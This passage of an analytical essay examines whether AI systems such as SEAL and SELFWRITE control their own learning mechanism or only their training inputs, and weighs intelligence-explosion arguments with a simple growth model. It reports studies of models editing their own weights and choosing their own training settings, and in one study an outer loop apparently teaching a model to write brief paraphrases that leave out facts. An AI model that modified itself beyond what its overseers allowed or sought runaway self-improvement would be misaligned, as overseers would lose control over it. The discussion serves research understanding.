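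The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several self-edits for each piece of material, and the procedure trains a fresh copy of the model on each one. The researchers then pick out self-edits that raised the copies' scores and fine-tune the original model to write more like them. They also tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for this step, but training with them was unstable.

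Each new round starts from this improved model. SEAL discards the copies trained on the material, so over the rounds the model gets better at writing self-edits but does not accumulate what the copies learned.

### Answering questions without the passage

In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had to learn passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions about them. The model could already understand these passages when they were in its prompt, so the experiment tested whether it could store the information in its weights. The model was prompted to list a passage's implications, and a copy of the model then trained on the passage and the list together.

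Reinforcement took two rounds. In each one, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained and tested three copies per self-edit to average out luck. That came to 750 small training runs a round, which took about six hours on two high-end processors. They kept only the best self-edit for each passage. The final test used 200 other passages and 974 questions:

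| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own list, before reinforcement | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own list, after reinforcement | 47.0% |

The passage alone barely helped. Restating the same information in other ways helped much more, and reinforcement added another 7.3 points.

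The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model for "a long list" of implications, it scored 49.3% without reinforcement, higher than its score after two rounds of reinforcement with the original prompt. Reinforcement may therefore have worked partly by making the self-edits longer. But it raised the score with all five prompts they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, and the highest score was 55.6%.

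These results come from copies that each learned a single passage. In another test, the researchers updated one model on a series of passages, retesting it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually as updates accumulated but did not collapse. The reward did not discourage forgetting, because it was based only on the current passage.

### Choosing training settings

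The other experiment let the model choose some of its own training settings. The experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. For each puzzle, a model with 1 billion parameters filled in a form with four switches, which controlled ways of making extra training examples, such as rotating or resizing the grids. The model also chose a learning rate (the step size of gradient descent), the number of passes through the data, and whether the loss should count every token (a word or fragment of text) or only those in the output.

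The researchers picked 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, all of which this model could solve after fine-tuning with well-chosen settings. The model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, and 29 of these 40 attempts succeeded after reinforcement (72.5%), compared with 8 (20%) before it. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. With settings that people had designed, it solved all eight, which is unsurprising given how the researchers picked the puzzles.

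One human configuration worked for every puzzle, so the model could do well by learning to choose the same good settings each time. The jump from 20% to 72.5% is evidence that reinforcement can teach a model sensible settings. These puzzles cannot test whether it can also teach a model to recognise that one puzzle needs different settings from another.

### Which parts the model controls

One inner update in SEAL is

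θ′ = U_H(θ, D)

where θ is the model's current weights, D is the data in the self-edit, H is the training settings, U is the fine-tuning procedure and θ′ is the new weights. Writing D is influence over inputs, and choosing H is control over the learning mechanism.

| Part of SEAL | Who decides, for the questions | Who decides, for ARC | The model's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model, following a human prompt | The model, by switching ready-made transformations on or off | Influence over inputs |
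| Learning rate and number of passes | Researchers | The model | Control over the mechanism, for one update |
| Which tokens the loss counts | Researchers | The model, from two options | Control over the criterion, for one update |
| Optimizer and size of the LoRA weights | Researchers | Researchers | None |
| Reward and outer loop | Researchers | Researchers | None |

The model therefore had no control over the mechanism in its best-known result, the rise to 47.0%. In the ARC experiment, the researchers decided which settings the model could choose, but it could pick any learning rate.

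A learning rate is a borderline case, like the adjustable step size described earlier. In the delivery program, a step size of 0.125 would take the weight from 3 to exactly 5 after a 2 km trip, but from 3 to 11 after an accurate record of a 4 km trip. Newton's method takes it to 5 in both cases, whereas a program that can only set the step size must pick a new one for each record. SEAL's model has similarly narrow control, since it can choose settings for one update but can't replace gradient descent with a different kind of rule.

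SEAL's model writes training text and fills in forms, but the code that trains it stays the same throughout the experiment. Some enthusiasts described SEAL as something much more radical. VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* quotes the co-founder of a marketing company, who wrote that MIT had built an AI that can "rewrite its own code to get smarter".

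A better argument that SEAL changes how it learns depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the text that reaches the fine-tuning procedure, reinforcement only improves the inputs. But if it is the original passage, the model's writing is an early stage of the learning mechanism, and reinforcement has changed what the whole system learns from a passage. Both descriptions are accurate, and in both, the writing improves through an outer loop that the researchers designed and the model cannot edit.

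### Student notes and separate teachers

Zweiger and colleagues compare SEAL to a student who prepares for an exam by rewriting the lectures and textbook as notes. The notes change what she studies but not how her memory works, so the comparison supports the view that SEAL mainly influences its inputs.

The comparison between a language model that writes its own training data and a student who writes notes is inexact in two ways. A student learns something while she writes her notes, but a language model's weights stay the same until fine-tuning begins. A student also cannot study five versions of her notes, with her memory reset before each one, to find out which works best. SEAL can run that experiment because it can copy the model, and its outer loop depends on the experiment.

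The paper also notes that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits and be rewarded according to how much the student improved. By the replay check, this would make no difference to an update if the teacher happened to write the same text and settings. The experiment with GPT-4.1 roughly matches this arrangement, and its result came within 0.7 points of SEAL. GPT-4.1 had not been trained to teach this particular student, so a teacher that had been might have done better than both.

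A model that writes its own lessons does not need a stronger model to teach it, which is convenient. A more interesting possibility is that what the model learns could improve the lessons it writes later. A model that had absorbed a chemistry textbook might write better notes on its next chemistry paper, and a separate teacher would not get that benefit. SEAL's training does not use this feedback, because it discards the copies that learned the material. The test with a series of passages did keep each update, but it measured how much the model forgot, not whether its later self-edits improved.

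Jyo Pari, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that larger models write more useful self-edits, and compared them to students whose study techniques improve over time. This makes the feedback more plausible because it suggests that more capable models write better lessons. But comparing a small model with a large one does not show whether a model can become more capable through its self-edits.

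### Letting the model design the template

In SEAL, a human-written prompt told the model what kind of text to write. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Its 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own template, which contained six training settings and an instruction for turning any passage into training text. One setting was the size of the LoRA weights, which limits how complex a change the fine-tuning can make. The update procedure stayed fixed and trained the model to predict each next token of the text.

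They ran one version in which the model had no record of earlier templates, and another in which it saw the two best and two worst so far from an archive. For comparison, they used two human templates from SEAL, one for generating implications of a passage and one for rewriting it in a few different ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 passages after each round of outer-loop training.

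| Template | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, implications | 20.3 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| Human, rewriting | 50.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 40.7 |
| The model's own, no archive | 26.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| The model's own, with archive | 4.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 37.7 | 36.5 |

The model's best template reached 45.1%, and the best human-written one scored 50.3% before any training. These scores can't be compared with SEAL's because Cheong and colleagues used a newer model and a different grader, and left the original passage out of the training data.

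The 4.4% illustrates the risk of letting a model choose its own settings. Cheong and colleagues blame the learning rate, which was 50% higher than the one SEAL's researchers had used and badly damaged the edited copies. The delivery program's jump to 11 was a smaller case of the same problem. The template also asked for hypothetical scenarios and alternative explanations, which probably did not help a model that had to remember facts. Once the archive listed some of the failures, the model moved to safer settings and recovered.

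It then stopped exploring. The similarity among the five instructions it proposed each round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, and their settings became exactly the same. Without the archive, the similarity rose to about 0.92, and the model settled on metaphors and paradoxes, such as comparing photosynthesis to a factory. Cheong and colleagues think the outer loop caused this by training the model to imitate a handful of winners. They suggest rewarding new templates for being different.

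The archive also makes the 45.1% less impressive as a discovery. The researchers started it with human templates from SEAL, including the two best, and advised the model in the prompt to stay close to these templates' settings. The model's final template, for writing paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, roughly combines the two best. So a wider choice of data and settings did not lead the model to a better way of learning than people had already found, at least at this size and with this outer loop.

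The outer loop could also do harm by itself. Scores with the human rewriting template fell by almost ten points over four rounds, although in SEAL they had risen by about six points over two rounds with the same template. The self-edits got shorter as the scores fell, and Cheong and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to write brief, safe paraphrases that left out facts. Including the original passage in the training data, as SEAL does, may protect against this.

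### Indirect and direct self-improvement

Ren and colleagues distinguish two modes of self-improvement for agents. In the indirect mode, an agent generates experience, evaluations or synthetic data, and an update rule uses these to change the agent. In the direct mode, the agent edits its own components, such as its prompts, memory, tools or control code. The training data written in SEAL clearly fit the indirect mode. A learning rate fits less well, because the model specifies it directly but it takes effect only through the optimizer.

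This division is close to the one between influencing inputs and controlling the learning mechanism, but the direct mode also includes edits that don't change how a system learns. An agent that saves a customer's address in its memory edits one of its components but changes only its learned state. If it rewrites the code that decides what to save, it changes how it learns from every later conversation.

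Ren and colleagues also pair the indirect mode with changes to a model's weights and the direct mode with changes to its scaffold. Two systems from November 2026 do not fit this pairing because their models edit their own weights directly.

### Models that edit their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice problems. They blocked every tool that computes gradients or trains a network, so the model could change its weights only by writing ordinary code. It could run itself a limited number of times to compare its answers before and after an edit.

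In the best of eight sessions, the model added 0.5 to one type of parameter throughout the network, and its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edit led it to leave fewer answers unfinished. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. In five of the eight sessions, the model decided not to submit an edit. Smaller models from the same family did worse. One with 9 billion parameters added random noise to its weights, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

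The model in these sessions wrote directly to its learned state, not to an update rule, much as the delivery program would if it overwrote its weight with 5. Fan and colleagues also started every session from the original weights, so no edited model made the next edit.

Zhang and Li (2026) took that further step in *Recursive Self-Editing*. In their system, SELFWRITE, a 27-billion-parameter model answers 500 mathematics problems four times each, then examines its answers and internal activity. It writes a program that computes a change to its weights. A typical program measures how a layer's average activity differs between wrong and right answers and weakens that difference in the layer's output. The prompt suggests this approach. SELFWRITE collects eight such changes, tests each on 500 hidden problems and keeps the best one if it raises the score. The changed model then writes the next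 round of programs.

In SEAL's formula, the model chooses D and H while U stays the same. SELFWRITE's model writes a program that replaces U for one update, which gives it far more control over the learning mechanism than choosing a learning rate does. The designers still set the tools available to the program, the maximum size of a change, the hidden problems and the rule for accepting a change.

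The gains so far are small. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate test rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. On the hidden problems, the five rounds added 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. Zhang and Li write that the editor improves together with the model it edits, but a model can get better at mathematics without getting better at editing weights. Later rounds could also draw on records of earlier attempts, which would help even an unchanged editor. Having the original model write every edit would separate these effects, as a similar run did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but Zhang and Li do not report such a run.

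### Replacing the update rule

Each of SELFWRITE's programs produces one change and then has no further role, unless a later model reuses it. A system that fully replaced its update rule would keep learning with the new one. According to Zhang and Li, other recent systems that update a model's weights, including MetaRSI, SIA and MASS, use a fixed optimizer for the update. MetaRSI, for example, proposes training recipes but does not invent the method that carries them out.

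Two surveys from October 2026 find a similar limit in older methods for automating learning. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* notes that meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, changes how a model learns but makes those changes by a fixed rule. The same is true of automated searches for network designs and training settings. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a controller that proposes network designs and learns from how well they perform, while the rule that trains the controller never changes. SEAL's writer also learns from the results of its self-edits by a rule it cannot revise.

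*MMLA-RSI* (Zou and Donz, 2026) describes a design that would remove this limit. The current update rule trains a proposer to suggest a replacement for that rule, and an independent evaluator tests the suggestion. If it passes, the new rule takes over, including for training the next proposer. A better rule could therefore help produce an even better one, which is what Yudkowsky meant by a strongly self-improving process.

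The design allows only rules that follow a template called clipped momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous steps and cannot exceed a maximum size. A new rule can change only how quantities such as the step size vary with feedback. The program that interprets the rules and the evaluator that approves them also stay fixed. Zou and Donz have tested some of the components. In one study, keeping the updates that a model had made from feedback greatly reduced its errors in choosing programs, but in another, keeping them made its predictions worse. They have not yet run the full cycle, so it is unknown whether a rule produced this way would help to find a better one.

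## When chosen inputs produce a new way of learning

In an online discussion in 2012, one commenter defined learning as collecting data by interacting with an outside system, and self-modification as having direct read and write access to one's own source code. Another replied that this assumes a sharp distinction between code and data, which does not always exist because a piece of code can also be data. This is the most serious objection to distinguishing influence over inputs from control over the learning mechanism. If data can contain a program, a system that chooses its data might be able to give itself a new way of learning.

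Suppose someone rebuilds the delivery program so that it stores its update rule as text, next to the weight. A short fixed routine applies the stored rule to each delivery record that arrives. If a new rule arrives instead, the routine stores it in place of the old one. The program starts with gradient descent, then requests an item that contains Newton's method. It learns from later records in a new way, although the routine has not changed. In the earlier formula, the routine is U and the stored rule is part of the learned state.

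The original delivery program cannot do this, because it only does arithmetic with its records. The second commenter accepted that such a system learns without modifying itself, as long as it keeps code and data apart and its code stays the same. Neural networks are harder to judge, because nothing in a network marks some weights as facts and others as instructions, and ordinary training can produce a network that learns in a way nobody programmed.

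### A network that learned to learn

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, to play pairs of slot machines. Each machine had its own randomly drawn chance of paying out, and the network had 100 pulls to earn as much as it could before it faced a new pair. At each step it received its last choice, the resulting reward and the number of the pull. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights over 20,000 pairs.

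The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs. It still learned which machine in each pair to prefer. It lost less potential reward than two well-known algorithms for this problem, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the optimal method, Gittins indices. These results come from the best five of 100 training runs with different settings. The researchers picked those five using half of the test pairs and scored them on the other half. When they stopped telling the network about its rewards, it did no better than chance.

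This approach, called meta-reinforcement learning, uses two learning algorithms. The outer algorithm changes the network's weights slowly, over thousands of pairs, while the inner one works within a single pair and changes only the network's activity. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) describes a similar system in which the weights encode a fast learning algorithm and the activity stores that algorithm's current state.

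The inner learner depends on the tasks the network trained on. Wang and colleagues also used linked pairs of machines, in which one machine's chance of paying out was one minus the other's. In one version, the chances were 75% and 25%. If the first machine pulled doesn't pay out, an ideal learner for these pairs infers a 75% chance that the other machine is the better one, and a 62.5% chance that it will pay out on the next pull. An ideal learner for unrelated machines would keep its estimate for the second machine at 50%, because the loss tells it nothing about that machine. Different training tasks can therefore lead a network to draw different conclusions from the same experience, even when the outer algorithm is the same.

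However, the researchers chose those tasks. The network influenced only which machine's payouts it saw, so it did not choose its new way of learning.

### Learning from a prompt

A language model can learn from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt gives the meanings of a few invented words, the model can use them in its answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a fixed network behaving "like an adaptive learner", since the weights stay frozen and only the network's hidden states change as it reads. The ability appeared when developers trained models to predict text, though they did not originally design the training to produce it.

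Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could also find its label in the sequence.

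The test for in-context learning presented the network with two characters it had never seen, four times each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random. The network could do better than 50% only by learning from the sequence it was given. A separate test measured how well it had memorised the labels of familiar characters.

Networks trained on more bursty sequences were better at learning from context and worse at recalling labels from their weights. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects. Both conditions were necessary for learning from context, and both are common in ordinary language. An article about an obscure composer may repeat the name a dozen times, and a reader might not see the name again for years.

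In these experiments a network usually specialised in either memorising characters or using context. It could do both, memorising common characters and using context for new ones, when some characters were much more common than others, roughly as words are in many languages. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that training data with many extreme cases help a model recognise which task it faces when conditions change, but make it generalise less well, especially from few examples.

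These results support the objection, because changing only the data can change how a network learns from everything it reads later. People chose the data in these experiments, but a model that writes its own training data, as SEAL's does, could in principle write sequences that strengthen or weaken its own in-context learning. SEAL's reward does not specifically encourage this, since it depends on answers about the current passage.

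### Notes that an agent writes to itself

A model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to long-term memory loss, and adds that all the examples have to fit in the prompt together. An agent can keep what it learned by saving notes and adding them to later prompts. In Reflexion, an agent design from 2023, these notes are the agent's written reflections on its errors.

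Some notes only add to what the agent knows. If an agent that estimates delivery times writes "Mill Road is closed until Friday", it will plan a different route, but it will learn from its next mistake in the same way as before.

Other notes affect how the agent learns. Suppose deliveries really take 5 minutes per kilometre plus 4 minutes of loading, but the agent estimates 5 minutes per kilometre with no loading time. A 2 km trip then takes 14 minutes instead of the expected 10. If the agent attributes the error to its per-kilometre figure and corrects that figure by gradient descent with a step size of 0.05, the figure rises to 5.8, further from the true value. Now suppose the agent has written itself a note after several such failures: "Before changing the figure per kilometre, check the log for loading time." With this note in its prompt, it could respond to the same trip by adding 4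 minutes for loading and leaving the per-kilometre figure at 5.

Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish object-level skills, which act on the task, from meta-level skills, which act on the agent itself, for example by rewriting a prompt or reorganising its memory. Because the agent stores a meta-level skill as part of itself, it can use the skill to change that same skill. An agent with a note on how to write good notes could follow that note when revising it.

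This case fits the objection better than slot machines or handwritten characters, because the agent writes the note that changes how it later learns. The language model's weights and the code that trained them stay the same. The note is an input to the language model, but it changes the learning mechanism of the whole agent, which includes its stored notes.

### What a fixed mechanism can imitate

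In theory, a fixed mechanism can imitate a very wide range of learners. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt. A learning algorithm is a computable function that takes examples and produces predictions, so some prompt would make this transformer learn by Newton's method. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves the narrower result that a fixed transformer can behave like a neural network described in its prompt. More complicated networks may need longer prompts.

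These proofs show that a suitable transformer exists, not that any model in use is one. Other constructions set tighter limits in advance. According to *DeepThink* (2026), one by Hu and colleagues can imitate a chosen library of algorithms, but before building it, its designer has to fix the class of functions, the accuracy and the number of steps that a prompt can chain together.

Gradient descent can also imitate other ways of learning, because its effect depends on the weights it starts from. Suppose the delivery program multiplies distance by two weights instead of one. One copy starts with weights of 1 and 3, and another with 1.5 and 2. Both multiply the distance by 3 overall, so they make the same prediction for every trip. Each then takes one step with the same update rule and a step size of 0.01, using the record of the 2 km trip that took 10 minutes. The first copy's overall multiplier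 rises to about 4.68, and the second's to about 4.08.

Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that, for any learning procedure, a deep enough network has starting weights from which a single step of gradient descent can approximate that procedure as closely as desired. If there are several training examples, the procedure must ignore their order. The network needs depth because one step on one example can change each layer only in a simple way, and stacking layers combines many simple changes into a complicated one. The result also depends on the loss function, but it holds for two standard ones, squared error and cross-entropy.

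In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) showed that if any algorithm can learn a class of problems from examples in a reasonable time, then some network of reasonable size can learn it almost as well through gradient descent on one example at a time. A reasonable time or size here is one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Parts of their network work like a computer's circuits, and training leaves them almost unchanged. Other weights act as memory, and the circuits control how each training step changes them.

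The result depends on how many examples contribute to each step. One kind of rule outputs "yes" when an odd number of bits in a secret set are 1. A suitable algorithm can work out the set from individual examples. In an average over a large batch, the clues nearly cancel out, and a little noise hides what is left. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent with such averages cannot learn these rules in a reasonable time, whatever the starting weights. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that larger batches can work if the computer calculates the slopes precisely enough. The batch size times the rounding unit must be less than 1/8, so a batch of 32 needs a unit smaller than 1/256.

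Neither paper describes how practical networks learn. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable", since these choices include a step size so large that training keeps overshooting. They add that running the original algorithm directly would be much more efficient. Abbe and colleagues stress that their networks need extremely specific starting weights and that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no single network can learn everything that at least one algorithm can learn.

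In the proofs about gradient descent, a designer writes the new learner into the starting weights, which matters for the objection. Practical networks usually start from random weights, and the proofs do not show that a network could get from there to the designed weights by choosing its training data. They do refute the claim that a system whose weights change only by gradient descent can never learn in any other way.

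### Running a procedure and changing it

The best reply to the objection is that what counts as a change to the learning mechanism depends on the level of description and the period of time. When the rebuilt delivery program applies Newton's method to 1,000 records, it runs the same procedure 1,000 times and changes only its weight. Replacing gradient descent with Newton's method changes the procedure itself, although the fixed routine stays the same in both cases.

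Koch treats meta-reinforcement learning the same way. While the network plays one pair of slot machines, it follows a learned procedure that stays fixed, so Koch counts the episode as a local change. The change would be structural only if the procedure changed, which happens during training, when the outer algorithm adjusts the weights.

People can reasonably describe the same event at different levels. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores information about each word for use with later ones. Ren and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as temporarily changing the weights. In-context learning can therefore count as a change of weights or as the activity of a fixed network, depending on the level of description.

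The objection is partly right. The rebuilt delivery program can change how it learns by choosing its inputs, even if the code of its fixed routine is locked. To prevent this, an engineer would also have to control which items the routine accepts as rules. Choosing inputs can therefore give a program control over its update rule, but the two powers are still different, because the original delivery program can choose all its records without gaining any such control.

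The outer mechanism also limits which new procedures a system can reach. If the rebuilt program's routine always predicts by multiplying distance by a single weight, no rule it installs will let it represent loading time. Chan and colleagues found a practical limit of this kind when they trained recurrent networks on the same data as their transformers, with as many parameters. The recurrent networks did not develop in-context learning. The slot-machine network was recurrent and did learn to learn, but its training tasks required it, since every pair of machines was new. The procedures a network can acquire therefore depend on both its design and its data.

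A learned procedure may not last. In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, networks that had begun to learn from context did so less as training went on, and memorised more labels instead. Training under the outer rule favours correct predictions, and will replace one way of producing them with another if that reduces the loss. A system that has acquired a new way of learning under a fixed outer rule may be unable to protect it.

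### Giving a system the same material before and after

A practical way to test whether an experience has changed how a system learns is to copy the system before and after the experience, give both copies the same new material, and compare what they learn. Using the same material isolates a difference between the learners. The replay check instead used identical learners, to isolate the effect of their inputs.

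The copies should have equally high error on the new material at the start. Otherwise one copy may learn less simply because its error is already smaller, as happens when the delivery program processes the same record a second time.

For the slot-machine network, one could freeze the weights of two copies, one from before the 20,000 training pairs and one from after. Both copies would make the same pulls on a new pair, see the same results, and then choose a machine. The trained copy would tend to choose the better one, while the untrained copy, whose weights are random, would not. Training has therefore changed how the network learns. Playing a single pair afterwards does not change it, because the researchers reset the network's activity before each new pair, so it starts every pair in the same state.

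Chan and colleagues' test with unfamiliar characters comes close to this comparison. Networks with different training histories faced the same kind of new sequence, and those trained on bursty data learned more from it. Whether a single prompt changes how a model learns depends on what the prompt contains. A few more labelled examples may only add to what the model knows about the task. A warning that half of the labels are wrong could make the model learn less from each later example, but only until the prompt ends.

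Suppose two copies of the agent, only one of which has the note about Mill Road, both see a late delivery on another street. They should learn the same thing from it. If the copies differ instead in whether they have the note about loading time, one changes its figure per kilometre and the other doesn't. The note about loading time therefore changes how the agent learns, but only from mistakes the note covers and only while the agent keeps and follows it.

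Studying algebra also passes the test. A student who has studied it can work out a general rule from the same two delivery times, whereas before she might have remembered only the times themselves. She won't learn a poem any faster, though. Similarly, a statistics course can change what she learns from a later lecture that includes data. The content of the course may change how she learns, but choosing to take it does not.

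The test gives no clear answer when knowledge and method are hard to separate. A Spanish speaker's advantage in learning Italian may come only from the words she already half knows, and one could check this by first teaching those words to an English speaker. The same check would not work for algebra, because teaching someone what an algebra student knows would also teach them the method. Psychologists also cannot copy a person, so they would have to compare groups of people, who will differ in other ways.

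With neural networks, the test may be too sensitive. Copies that make identical predictions can still learn different amounts from the same record, as in the delivery program with two weights. Almost any training step will slightly change how a network responds to the next one, so a "yes" on the test means little. It is more useful to measure how large the difference is, how many kinds of new material it affects and how long it lasts. The 20,000 pairs of slot machines made a large and lasting difference to how the network learns about slot machines, while a typical single step makes a tiny one.

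## What intelligence-explosion arguments require

Arguments for an intelligence explosion require each gain in a machine's ability to make later gains come faster. A machine can sometimes meet this requirement with a learning mechanism that never changes, and control over its learning mechanism is not enough by itself to meet it. People tend to assume that the machine must rewrite the way it learns because the arguments usually describe a machine that improves itself.

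### Good's argument

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

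Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires more than each machine being able to design a better one. A gain in ability must also raise the rate of later gains by enough to outweigh whatever makes those gains harder. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, with each later gain half the size of the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, but none ever reaches 120. If each machine instead took a year to design one that scored 10 points higher, ability would grow forever at a steady pace, which is not an explosion either.

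The philosopher David Chalmers offered such a premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that the difference between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that plenty of people in Turing's day were cleverer than Turing but far worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are not the same.

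The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how long each round of improvement takes, as well as how large the improvement is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron leads to an average of k new ones, and the reaction grows if k is above 1. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. With the same k and no need for the delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve by rewriting software or buying access to existing computers will go through its rounds much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

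### Chollet's objection

In the 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, argued that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and a larger empire has more military means to expand. He thought science and civilisation were the closest things we have to a self-improving AI. In his view, our ability to solve problems lies mostly in shared tools such as books, mathematics and computers, which we use to develop better tools, and better artificial brains would be one more such tool. He thought this loop had produced only linear progress over a very long time because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

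In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky agreed that the world is full of self-improving systems if the term covers any process with at least one positive feedback loop. But these loops run at very different speeds. A savings account and a nuclear weapon both contain one, so the behavior of one such system can be a poor guide to the behavior of another. This answers Chollet's general claim well, though the two still disagree about how fast one particular loop would run, which is a factual question.

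Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky answered that the world economy does. But Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent progress in physics, mathematics and medicine had been linear, which he blamed on human bureaucracies. He also accepted that bottlenecks would greatly reduce any speed-up. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but could not do new physics or biology experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster.

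How much we can learn from the human record depends on whether the improver is only the brain or also includes our tools. If it includes them, as Chollet holds, then the improver has been getting better for centuries, and the modest speed of the result is evidence against an intelligence explosion. But this evidence comes from a loop in which human thought, an essential part, never got faster.

### A simple model

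A small model makes it possible to separate growth in the content from growth in the improver:

dK/dt = I · K^a

K is the knowledge or ability built up so far, starting at 1, and dK/dt is its growth rate. I is the strength of the improver. The exponent a measures how much existing knowledge helps with the next discovery, and is negative if discoveries get harder faster than knowledge makes them easier. If the improver is constant, I stays at 1. If the improver gets better as K grows, which Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, we can write I = K^b, with b above zero.

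| Improver | a | b | K at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 36 |
| Improving | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 22,000 |
| Improving | 0.5 | 0.75 | None, because K becomes infinite at time 4 |
| Improving | 0.2 | 0.3 | 36 |
| Constant | 1.25 | 0 | None, because K becomes infinite at time 4 |

In the first row, growth speeds up a little because existing knowledge helps with new discoveries. In the second, the improver benefits as well, so growth is exponential. In the third, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the third row means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

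The system in the fourth row continually makes its improver better, yet it ends up with the same result as the constant improver in the first row. In the last row, the improver never changes, but growth still explodes. The growth rate depends only on the sum of a and b, and growth explodes when that sum is above 1. One therefore cannot tell from a graph of K over time whether the improver was changing.

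A single improvement to the improver has a much smaller effect than a continuing one. If I is 2 from the start instead of 1, and a is 0.5, K reaches 121 at time 10, while the original system reaches it at time 20. The delivery program made a single improvement to its learning mechanism when it switched to Newton's method. It then learned faster from later records, but nothing it learned about delivery times helped it find a still better update rule, so its b was zero.

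### Acceleration with a fixed mechanism

The distinction between influence over inputs and control over the learning mechanism does not match the distinction between a and b. In the search for a cut-off, a system can greatly change its rate of growth through its inputs alone. Let K be the learner's precision, meaning one divided by the typical error of its estimate. With random examples, each label adds about 1 to K, so growth is linear and a is 0. If the learner instead chooses examples that halve the remaining interval, each label doubles K, so growth is exponential and a is 1. After ten labels, K is about 10 in the first case and about 1,000 in the second, although both learners use the same update rule.

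A program that locates a cut-off very precisely is no threat, because its range of predictors is tiny. A large neural network can represent far more, and nobody knows how capable it could become by choosing its inputs well. Yudkowsky himself cited the rapid rise of AlphaGo Zero, whose learning mechanism never changed, when arguing against Chollet. Evidence that a system's learning mechanism is fixed should therefore make an explosion seem less likely, because it removes one possible source of acceleration, but it does not rule one out.

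More computers are another source. Yudkowsky's account of how an AI could reinvest its gains includes larger and faster hardware as well as better algorithms. A trading program could spend its profits on more processors and run more copies of the same learning procedure to earn larger profits. The variable I would then rise with K even if the program could not choose its data or change its update rule.

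A system with complete control over the mechanism may also improve little. A Gödel machine can rewrite all its software, but if proving that a rewrite is useful gets harder as the machine improves, it may make a few good changes early and then almost none.

### Doubts about returns

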